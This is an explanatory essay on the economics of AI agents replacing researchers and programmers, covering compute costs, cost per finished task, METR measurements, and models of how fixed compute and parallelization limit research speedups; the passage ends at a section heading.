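# What happens when AI labour replaces researchers and programmers at near-zero cost

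## What does it mean for AI labour to cost almost nothing?

AI labour is work that an AI model does in place of a person, such as writing a program, running an experiment or summarising papers. It interests economists and AI researchers because its supply can grow much faster than the supply of human labour. Raising and teaching more human engineers takes a couple of decades, while a company can add AI engineers by starting more copies of a program it already owns, until it runs out of computers. If the copies are good enough to do research, including research on AI itself, the amount of research the world can do depends much less on the number of people available to do it.

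A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and inference is running the model afterwards. Both need compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips (GPUs and similar) in data centres. A copy is one running instance of a model. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. OpenAI's product announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists tasks its agent does, including analysing scientific data, installing and testing software, and troubleshooting problems on screen. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, here one more hour of AI work.

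### Training once and running many copies

Every human worker has to be educated separately, while a company pays to train a model only once. According to *Train once, deploy many*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, companies commonly train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) on tens of thousands of GPUs, but each running instance needs only a few dozen. Nobody could justify spending that much on a single student, who can hold only one job at a time, but the model can fill as many jobs as there are chips to run it.

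The essay also models how output depends on compute. Let T be training compute and I the compute used to run copies. Epoch AI assumes that doubling I doubles output, since twice as many copies of the same model can run. It also assumes that developers can substitute one kind of compute for the other, so that if T falls by a factor of x, output stays the same provided I rises by a factor of x^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Together, the two assumptions make output proportional to I × T^c. If c is 1, a company that doubles both T and I gets four times the output, because it runs twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. Human economies also benefit from better methods, but they can't copy their workers.

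Training and inference compute can be traded against each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and the calculation ignores any fall in prices as output grows. It also assumes that twice as many copies do twice the useful work. For research, that assumption is probably more doubtful, because a thousand copies of one model may well all come up with the same idea.

Copying can supply any number of trained AI workers, but they don't know the workplace, so someone still has to explain the project to them. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that an eight-hour horizon should be compared with eight hours of work by a new hire or remote contractor who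 has little background on the project, rather than by an experienced professional. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and produce results that no algorithm can score.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect that many automated researchers could run in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, as long as compute is available. The supply of AI researchers would therefore depend on chips and electricity, rather than on the births, schools and immigration that determine the supply of human researchers.

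### The steps of AI research

How much this helps depends on how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into stages, each with different requirements for people and machines.

Researchers begin by choosing a question. They come up with ideas, such as a technique that might improve performance or a possible cause of a model's odd behaviour, and decide which ones deserve scarce time and chips. Then they design an experiment, write and debug the code, and collect data for training or testing. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but in a large training run they have to spread the job over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in when something goes wrong. Finally they analyse the results, which usually suggest the next question.

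Cheap copies help most directly with coding and analysis, which are almost entirely thinking and typing. They help less with running experiments, since a training run that needs ten thousand GPUs for a week needs them no matter who wrote the code. People still have the most to do in choosing the question. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that it has large gaps when it has to choose the goals.

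### Copying, running and using

People who call AI labour nearly free may mean the cost of copying an AI, running it, or using what it produces, and these costs are very different.

Copying an AI system is practically free. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter, quoted in the blog post *Hutter on Singularity*, expected copying a digital mind to be as easy as copying software is today, unless someone deliberately installed copy protection. He thought the only expenses would be developing the mind and then the memory and computing needed to store and run it.

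Each hour of an agent's work uses chip time and electricity, so the marginal cost of AI labour is the cost of that compute. This may be small next to a salary, and it tends to fall as chips and software improve, but a company that runs ten times as many copies for the same number of hours still pays roughly ten times as much. A GPU running an agent also can't be used at the same time to train the next model or run an experiment, and when chips are scarce, that loss can matter more than the electricity bill.

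Using AI output takes human attention, because someone has to specify the task and check the result. In the economic model that Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as compute and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result can fall only so far because it depends on human time and experience. They use this difference to explain why AI products that produce chat replies, images and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can check these in seconds. Checking a long and consequential piece of work can take an expert days. Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because firms will be tempted to use the results unchecked.

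By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic says that carrying out the work "now costs almost nothing in human time" but still requires compute, and that human review of code has become a new bottleneck.

AI could do some of the checking too. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past very good engineers, so the reviewer saves human attention, but it would have missed the other two thirds. Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that AI systems share blind spots, so one system's approval of another's work can create false confidence. How far they are right is an empirical question, and the answer could differ a lot between code with thorough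 tests and a speculative research result.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours of work, in which they proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings.

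Copying the agents cost nothing, and running them cost about $18,000 in compute. Much of the human effort came before the agents started, when people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Most research questions come without a rubric, and for those the effort comes afterwards, when someone has to read what the agents did and decide whether to believe it. Even here, a good score was not conclusive, because the winning result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale production models.

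Copying an AI model costs almost nothing. Running a copy does cost money, and is at best cheap compared with a salary. Using the output costs more than almost nothing wherever an expert has to spend time checking it.

### Where the idea came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument about machines that do research. He imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument depends on how clever the machine is, and a single machine is enough to start the explosion.

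In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that programming an intelligence from scratch would prove too hard, and that engineers would instead scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. Such an "upload" could make copies of itself that were ready to work immediately, without a childhood or professional training. The upload population could then grow as fast as factories could build hardware for it. Hanson thought the remaining limits would be economic and political, depending on who would pay for copies and who would try to stop them. In one example, a contract lawyer agrees to any copy that could earn enough to find its life worth living. A few such people could fill the whole profession with their copies, at pay close to the least that any of them would accept.

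Hanson also saw that labour could sell for much more than it costs to supply. Training an upload for a trade might be expensive, and its owners might then charge well above marginal cost to recover the money, much as software companies do. AI companies could do the same to recover the cost of a training run.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote on the subject for the Singularity Institute, suggested a way to use copies that would be impossible with people. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) proposed that an employer save an emulated worker's state when it was most productive, rested and undistracted. For each short job, the employer would start a copy from that state and delete it once the job was done. Shulman guessed that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of under an hour. For longer jobs, the employer could save a new state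 after the worker had absorbed the background and copy that one instead, which would also deal with the newcomer problem that METR describes. The paper is about emulated brains, but in a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the idea of cheap copying to intelligent software in general.

*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg's summary of a talk with Shulman, argues that the number of copies of a human-level AI that could run on the day it first worked would depend on the available hardware. If the AI came early, it would need nearly all the computing power its makers could afford, leaving little for extra copies. If it came late, after decades of cheaper chips, they could run a great many at once. Today's models complicate the early case, because training one takes so much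 more hardware than running one. A company that has trained a model on 30,000 GPUs, and needs 30 for each instance, can run a thousand instances on the same chips when training ends.

More recent writers have given larger numbers. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that there would be enough compute within a few years for as many as 100 million "human-equivalent" researchers. In an interview with the news site Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research spoke of thousands or millions of copies at the level of a top scientist, in a field where perhaps only dozens of people now drive the biggest innovations. He also named limited compute as the strongest objection to the explosive growth that might follow.

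AI agents in late 2026 are useful but still uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to figures OpenAI released in November, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. The same month, Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

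## What does an AI worker cost, and how many can be run?

A company that gives an agent a task pays for compute, failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work. The useful figure is therefore the cost per finished task, which can be several times the cost of a single run.

### The cost of a finished task

Suppose each attempt uses c dollars of compute, takes h dollars' worth of someone's time to set up and check, and succeeds with probability p. The company keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. Let N be the average number of attempts. The company always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − p that attempt fails and the company has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. Each attempt costs c + h, so a finished task costs (c + h)/p on average.

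In an illustrative case, a programming task would take a person four hours at $150 an hour, or $600. Each attempt by an agent costs $40 in compute, plus $50 for the same person to spend 20 minutes checking it. The agent succeeds half the time, close to the 46% that Udinmwen reports for OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours, so a finished task costs an average of (40 + 50)/0.5 = $180. If compute becomes free, the cost falls only to $100, because someone still has to check two attempts for every success. Reducing it further would require faster checking or an agent that fails less often.

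Human checking limits output as well as cost. A person who spends an eight-hour day only checking can get through 24 attempts, of which 12 succeed. Those 12 tasks would have taken an engineer 48 hours by hand, so one checker produces as much as six engineers, even if the agents are free and however many copies of them the company runs.

The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure, and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The second assumption is often wrong, because an agent that fails for lack of some skill will probably fail again. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. Retrying is then useless, so the company does best to try once and hand the failures to a person, for an average of $40 + $50 + 0.5 × $600 = $390 per task. Free compute would lower that only to $350. On these numbers, most real work probably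 costs between $180 and $390 per task, which is still less than the $600 for a person.

Failures can also do damage. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note by a financial data firm, puts the cost of a failure near zero for drafting or internal search, and at hundreds of dollars for a wrong answer that reaches a customer or a regulator. In its worked example, each failure costs $17, about ten minutes of an employee's time. A Claude Opus model that succeeds nine times in ten finishes the task for about $2.56, while Meta's Muse Spark, which succeeds three times in four, finishes it for about $5.83. These figures imply that an attempt costs about 60 cents with Opus and 12 cents with Muse Spark, so Muse Spark costs more than twice as much per finished task even though each attempt costs a fifth as much.

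### What agents have cost on measured tasks

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the hourly cost of AI agents was rising or falling. He used a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grew with spending per task. Ord divided the spending by the horizon, so a model that needed $20 a task to reach a two-hour horizon would cost $10 an hour. Each model had a budget that gave the best value, beyond which extra spending lengthened its horizon by less and less. At those budgets, hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer.

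The same models cost far more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the longest it could complete half the time. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising. If so, models might be able to do a task well before it made financial sense to use them. He also warned that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of an older one, and that the true costs might be several times lower.

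A later reanalysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion from Ord's. It compared the cost of each successful run on tasks close to the model's own horizon with a person's pay for the same task. For recent models, the runs cost roughly 3% of the person's pay, with no upward trend as horizons lengthened. The results differ because a model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks. Ord's budget must cover those successes, but he divides it by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

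The reanalysis is also biased, because the long tasks a model completes are probably the easier and cheaper ones. But it seems the better guide for routine work, because a company can stop an agent that has spent too much. Ord's point about diminishing returns still applies to work at the edge of what a model can do, which includes much research.

METR (2026) measured those diminishing returns directly with what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The test problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps.

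To price the human work, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. They had spent about 24 hours on each, mostly on ideas that failed, and the six together gave a 9.8% improvement. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This excludes computing, on which each contestant spent only $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records.

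Six models then started from the record of March 2026. Each had five days, 32 H100s and up to $10,000 to spend on running the model and on experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, which would have cost roughly $2,500 in human labour, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, which would have cost roughly $3,750.

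If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, a company can't double the gain by running it twice. METR compares improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only some of the apples picks those quickly and cheaply, leaving almost none within reach for a second run. At the highest horizon, $3,300, the agent had achieved a speedup of about 1.3%, because that is what a person achieves for the same money. The rest of the agent's budget added very little.

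These results probably understate what agents can do now. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, all released in summer 2026. The study also measured agents working alone, while most researchers use them as assistants. But the speedrun suits agents unusually well, because anyone can check a result by running a program for two minutes. The contest's maintainer also would have accepted only about 70% of the two best models' improvements.

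Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free models would have made those runs only 10 to 30% cheaper. METR thinks its agents ran many experiments wastefully, and the human contestants used far less computing, so a better setup could change these proportions a lot.

### What AI companies spend on their own agents

METR's agents spent up to $2,000 a day each. By the autumn of 2026, that was an ordinary day's AI use for a researcher at OpenAI. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the median researcher's use at $14 a day in late March. OpenAI put it above $600 by mid-August, when the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. According to OpenAI's November update, the median in October was about $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile about $23,000.

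METR uses a rate of $150 an hour for a junior AI researcher, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The median OpenAI researcher was therefore using agents worth about twice that amount, and the heaviest users about nineteen times that amount. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Anthropic disclosed a similar change in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, picks out the relevant line. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude at list prices grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month on average. In April, the monthly value passed the company's spending on staff, excluding pay in shares.

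Few other companies spend close to this much. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip and AI industries, found that many technologically advanced Fortune 500 companies spend well under $2,000 a year on AI per employee. The median OpenAI researcher used more than that in a day.

All the internal figures use API prices, which companies charge outside customers for inference, usually by the token (a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes). Neither company pays these prices for its own use, and the newsletter The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what its internal use costs. Companies usually set API prices above the marginal cost of chips and power because they also hope to recover the cost of training, pay their staff and make a profit.

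Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the gap between API prices and the cost of supply. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and compute and infrastructure costs of $9.863 billion, or $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of those costs. If the costs include training and research, the markup on inference alone must be larger. At a ratio of 1.72, agent use worth $2,400 at API prices would cost about $1,400 to supply. OpenAI's ratio may be quite different, but its markup would have to be very large for the cost of supply to be trivial next to a salary.

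The programmer Simon Willison worked out in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that the two companies have charged large business customers the listed API price for their coding agents since April 2026. A company thinking of replacing an engineer with agents should therefore use API prices, while a forecast of research inside OpenAI or Anthropic should start from a lower figure.

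AI spending is also easier to reverse than spending on staff. Neely notes that a company can cut its metered use in an afternoon. It can run a thousand copies one week and none the next, without hiring or laying off anyone.

### Falling prices and rising spending

The price of a given level of ability falls as models improve. Anthropic reported in its IPO filing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A better model can cost less per task at the same price per token if it wastes fewer steps and fails less often.

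Changes in list prices can overstate or understate what customers save. *The Price of Tokenmaxxing*, an essay by the venture capital firm Madrona, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written in April 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists its successor, Sonnet 5, at $2 and $10, a third less per token. But newer Claude models divide text into smaller pieces, so the same text comes to about 30% more tokens, and the price of processing a given page fell by only about 13%. A customer could save more than that if the new model needed fewer attempts, or less if it wrote at greater length.

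Spending rises anyway, because use grows faster than prices fall. If the cost of a task drops by 40%, total spending rises once a company runs more than 1.67 times as many tasks, which is easy to do. In the four-hour example, using an agent makes sense once (c + h)/p is below $600, so every fall in c or rise in p makes agents worth using for more tasks. People also move to the newest model, which may cost more. Willison notes that GPT-5.5 launched at twice the API price of an earlier model.

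When chips are scarce, running an AI agent can cost a company more than it spends on chips and power. Suppose an agent costs $5 an hour in chips and power, and a customer would pay $12 for the same capacity. If the company has idle chips, an hour of internal work costs it $5. If every chip is busy, the hour costs the $12 the customer would have paid. If the chips could instead run an experiment worth $20 to the company, the hour costs $20. The $12 and $20 are opportunity costs, the value of the best alternative use the company gives up. An API price overstates what the company pays for its chips, but it can be a fair estimate of the cost of internal use when customers are waiting.

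Chips seem to have been scarce in 2026. Sacra reports that Anthropic took on about $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. At OpenAI, new security rules in August restricted where researchers could run Astra, then its newest class of model. Within a week, the number of GPUs allotted to Astra in the training work that OpenAI tracked had fallen by 59.2%, but other models had taken up about 85% of the freed GPUs.

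Better AI can raise the opportunity cost of chip time. When a new model does more useful work per hour on the same chip, that hour is worth more to everyone who wants it. AI labour can therefore become much cheaper per task while chip time stays expensive, and the cost of a task will not reach zero as long as the chips could be doing other valuable work.

### How many copies can run

The number of copies that can run is roughly the number of chips available divided by the number each copy needs. In the previous section's example, the cluster has 30,000 GPUs and each instance needs 30, so it can run 1,000 instances. But one instance can serve many agents at once, because each time the chips read the model's weights from memory, they can generate a token for every agent in a batch. If 30 agents share an instance, each needs the equivalent of one GPU, and the cluster can run 30,000 agents.

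Agents doing AI research also need chips for experiments, which drastically lowers the estimate of how many can run. The table uses the same 30,000 GPUs. The numbers of agents sharing an instance are assumptions, and the 32 GPUs for experiments are what METR gave each agent in the speedrun.

| Agents sharing an instance | GPUs per agent for running the model | GPUs per agent for experiments | Agents on 30,000 GPUs |
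|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 4 | 6,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 32 | about 910 |
| 300 | 0.1 | 32 | about 935 |

If each agent needs 32 GPUs for its experiments, making the model ten times cheaper to run adds only about 25 agents. A company writing ordinary software is closer to the case in the second row, and could run nearly ten times as many agents.

Another way to estimate the number of agents is to divide compute spending by the cost of each agent. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the third quarter come to about $107 million a day. At METR's $2,000 a day for an agent and its experiments, that would pay for about 54,000 agents. If the agents ran no experiments, METR's breakdown implies $200 to $600 a day each, or roughly 180,000 to 540,000 agents. Anthropic can run its own models for less than METR paid, so the true numbers could be higher.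 But most of its chips are probably used for serving customers and training, and if a tenth were free for research agents, Anthropic could run about 5,400 agents with experiments.

Even 540,000 AI workers would be less than a hundredth of the 100 million "human-equivalent" researchers that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted. To reach that number, a company would need far more compute, far more efficient inference or copies that each do the work of many people.

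Far fewer copies are in actual use. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour workdays) for every human workday, or roughly one copy running day and night for each researcher. In June, OpenAI found that the top 1% of its internal users each regularly ran agents for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day, equivalent to at least two and a half copies running nonstop. An hour of an agent's running time may produce more or less than an hour of a person's work.

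A company can also run fewer copies at higher speed by using smaller batches. Each agent then gets its next token sooner, but the chip does less total work. The extra speed is worth paying for when a project has many steps that depend on one another, since additional copies can't start a step until the previous one is finished. It helps less when agents spend their time waiting for experiments. In METR's earlier trials, each agent had only eight GPUs. When METR gave agents more GPUs and let them run experiments in parallel, they waited less and spent their inference budget about twice as fast.

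Using a larger model, or letting each copy write out more reasoning before it acts, also leaves a company with fewer copies for the same money. In the four-hour example, doubling the compute for each attempt from $40 to $80 saves money if it raises the success rate from 50% to more than 72%. At 72%, with $50 for checking each attempt, a finished task costs (80 + 50)/0.72, or about $180, the same as before. If a program can check the result for free, doubling the compute cannot save money, because a finished task already costs 40/0.5 = $80 and the more expensive attempt would have to succeed every time just to match that. Large numbers of cheap copies therefore suit problems with automatic tests, such as making a program run faster, while fewer copies that are more often right are better when an expert has to read every result.

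## Does more research labour produce more progress if computing power stays fixed?

Suppose a company's AI agents can do everything its researchers do, and it runs enough of them to multiply its research labour by 900 without adding chips for experiments. Research would almost certainly speed up, but by much less than 900 times. Five AI researchers considered a similar case in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), and most of their guesses were between 2 and 20 times faster.

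Part of the loss comes from the parallelization penalty, because agents that work at the same time repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The rest comes from the compute bottleneck, because researchers have to test most ideas by experiment, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments, however many agents propose them.

### Why a thousand copies do less than a thousand times the work

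Some steps in research have to follow one another. A project might take one researcher 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and coding and 40 spent waiting for training runs, each of which depends on the results of the last. If a thousand copies of that researcher could divide the thinking and coding perfectly, they would finish that part in under two hours, but the project would still take just over 40 days. A thousand times the labour would make the project only about 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

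Copies of an AI can't divide the thinking perfectly either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. A manufacturer that doubles its factories, workers and materials can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a company that doubles its research teams may get the same algorithm twice, and finding it again is worth almost nothing.

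Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat each other's ideas. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He calls this lack of variety a severe limitation today, but expects developers to overcome it because they can alter a model far more than anyone can alter a person.

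Agents also have to agree on who does what, read each other's results and merge their code. One researcher Forethought interviewed worried that AI workers would create work for one another by reviewing each other's changes, as engineers do in a growing company. Another expected large gains, because human companies lose a lot to poor communication and conflicting goals, and workers with identical weights might avoid some of those losses.

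Economists usually represent all these losses with one exponent, λ. If research effort rises n-fold, progress speeds up by a factor of n^λ. With λ = 1, there is no loss. With λ = 0.7, a thousand copies do the work of about 126, and with λ = 0.5, the work of about 32. Nobody has measured λ well for AI agents.

In an example of large-scale parallel work, agents run by Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, tried to reduce the number of steps a small model needs to reach a fixed standard. They changed the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) and some related settings. Over about 10,000 training runs, which used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs, they cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. The agents were very good at testing many settings and combining methods, and many copies can share this work.

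We can't infer the size of the penalty from a gain of only 2% in 10,000 runs, because people had probably already found the easier improvements. To separate the two effects, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

### A ceiling on parallel research

In the standard growth model, even a low λ lets a company reach any speed by adding enough agents. With λ = 0.5, a million times the effort would give a thousand times the pace. A 2025 Epoch AI essay by Ho and Whitfill pointed out the odd implication that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though their experiments would take longer than that to run.

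Trammell's model adds an input that the standard one leaves out, which he calls parallelization technology. This means the tools and methods that let a group divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. A company's effective research is the smaller of two quantities: the research input it has and the most input its current tools can use at once. If a company has 100,000 agents but can keep only 5,000 usefully busy, another 100,000 agents would add nothing, while better coordination tools could double its output.

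His example is a robot factory. No number of engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, which would raise P. His example from AI research is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents so that a single project can make good use of more compute.

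How much the ceiling matters depends on how fast P rises. If P grows at least as fast as R, the standard models are right. If it grows more slowly than R but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively, but later than those models predict. If P grows only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. These cases assume that better software keeps adding to the number of copies, which the next section covers.

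Trammell expects P to jump when agents replace people, since agents can easily share code, logs and context. He doesn't claim to know which case applies, because hardly anyone has studied how quickly P grows. His argument seems a strong objection to forecasts that date runaway progress by assuming that millions of agents would be useful immediately. It is weaker against the prediction of a large speedup from today's level, because in mid-August OpenAI was running only about one copy around the clock for each researcher, which is probably well below any ceiling.

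### How compute limits what labour can do

Perfectly coordinated agents would still need chips for their experiments. Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of AI software progress, L is research labour (human and AI), and K is the compute available for experiments. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 5 means progress five times as fast as now. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters relative to compute at today's mix of the two. ρ (rho) determines how well one input can substitute for the other.

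The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of zero, research requires labour and compute in fixed proportions. Below 1, the two are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

Take 900 times the labour, the same compute, and a = 0.5:

- At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and Y = 1/(0.5/900 + 0.5), or almost exactly 2.
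- At 0.83, ρ is −0.2. Since 900^−0.2 is about 0.257, Y = (0.5 × 0.257 + 0.5)^−5, or about 10.
- At 1, the formula turns into L^a × K^(1−a), so Y is the square root of 900, which is 30.

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the speed of progress approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5, unlimited labour can make progress 2 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5 and 32 times faster at 0.83, while at 1 there is no ceiling.

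| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 900 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | no limit |

The elasticity makes little difference to the result of a tenfold increase in labour, but the result of a millionfold increase depends almost entirely on it. These figures don't include the parallelization penalty. With λ = 0.7, the penalty reduces a speedup of 10 to about 5.

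The choice of a, labour's weight, also matters, and 0.5 is probably too high. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of what frontier AI companies spend on research. In a competitive market, that would put labour's weight at one third. With 900 times the labour, progress would then be about 10 times faster at an elasticity of 1, instead of 30, and about 4 times faster at 0.83. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, in Inference Magazine, quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that ten times the compute would make work on the Gemini models perhaps five times faster. At an elasticity of 1, that implies a weight of about 0.7 on compute. Both estimates of compute's weight are rough, but they come from different kinds of evidence and nearly agree.

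The example also assumes that the agents run on chips that aren't needed for experiments. If the company has to give up half its experimental compute to run them, then with a = 0.5 progress is 21 times faster at an elasticity of 1, about 6 times faster at 0.83, and no faster at 0.5. Inference Magazine concludes that a company should run no copies unless their ideas are better than those of its best researchers. That would be right only if extra labour were nearly worthless. In most of METR's speedrun trials, the experiments cost much more than running the agents, so the agents could run on far fewer than half the chips.

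### Estimating the elasticity from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They gathered 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. For each, they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the rental price of computing, and the compute used for research.

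Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade. A company that can easily use compute in place of people should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee, while one that needs them in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. If H is the number of staff, w their pay and r the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will follow

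ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu could therefore read σ off as the slope of a line through the data. With σ = 2, for example, compute per employee quadruples when pay doubles relative to the price of compute.

The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. At that value, 900 times as much labour with compute fixed would make progress about 300 times faster in the worked example.

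For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw compute, because as models grow, a company may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. They divided each company's research compute by its training compute, which gives the number of experiments it can run near the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, 900 times the labour would bring no speedup without more experiments.

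The two calculations give opposite answers because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. In both, companies shifted spending away from staff. If compute is the right input, companies bought more of it as it got cheaper, as we would expect if it can replace labour. If experiments are the right input, companies spent more on them as they became more expensive relative to pay, as we would expect if researchers can't work without them.

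The second estimate relies on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was one to three, and they applied it to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong.

The first estimate has better data but is sensitive to how the price of compute is measured. Calculating that price another way lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to bring back a ceiling on progress. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer. Treating either number as a measurement would be a mistake, but the estimates do show that the compute bottleneck depends heavily on whether researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models.

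### What five AI researchers expected

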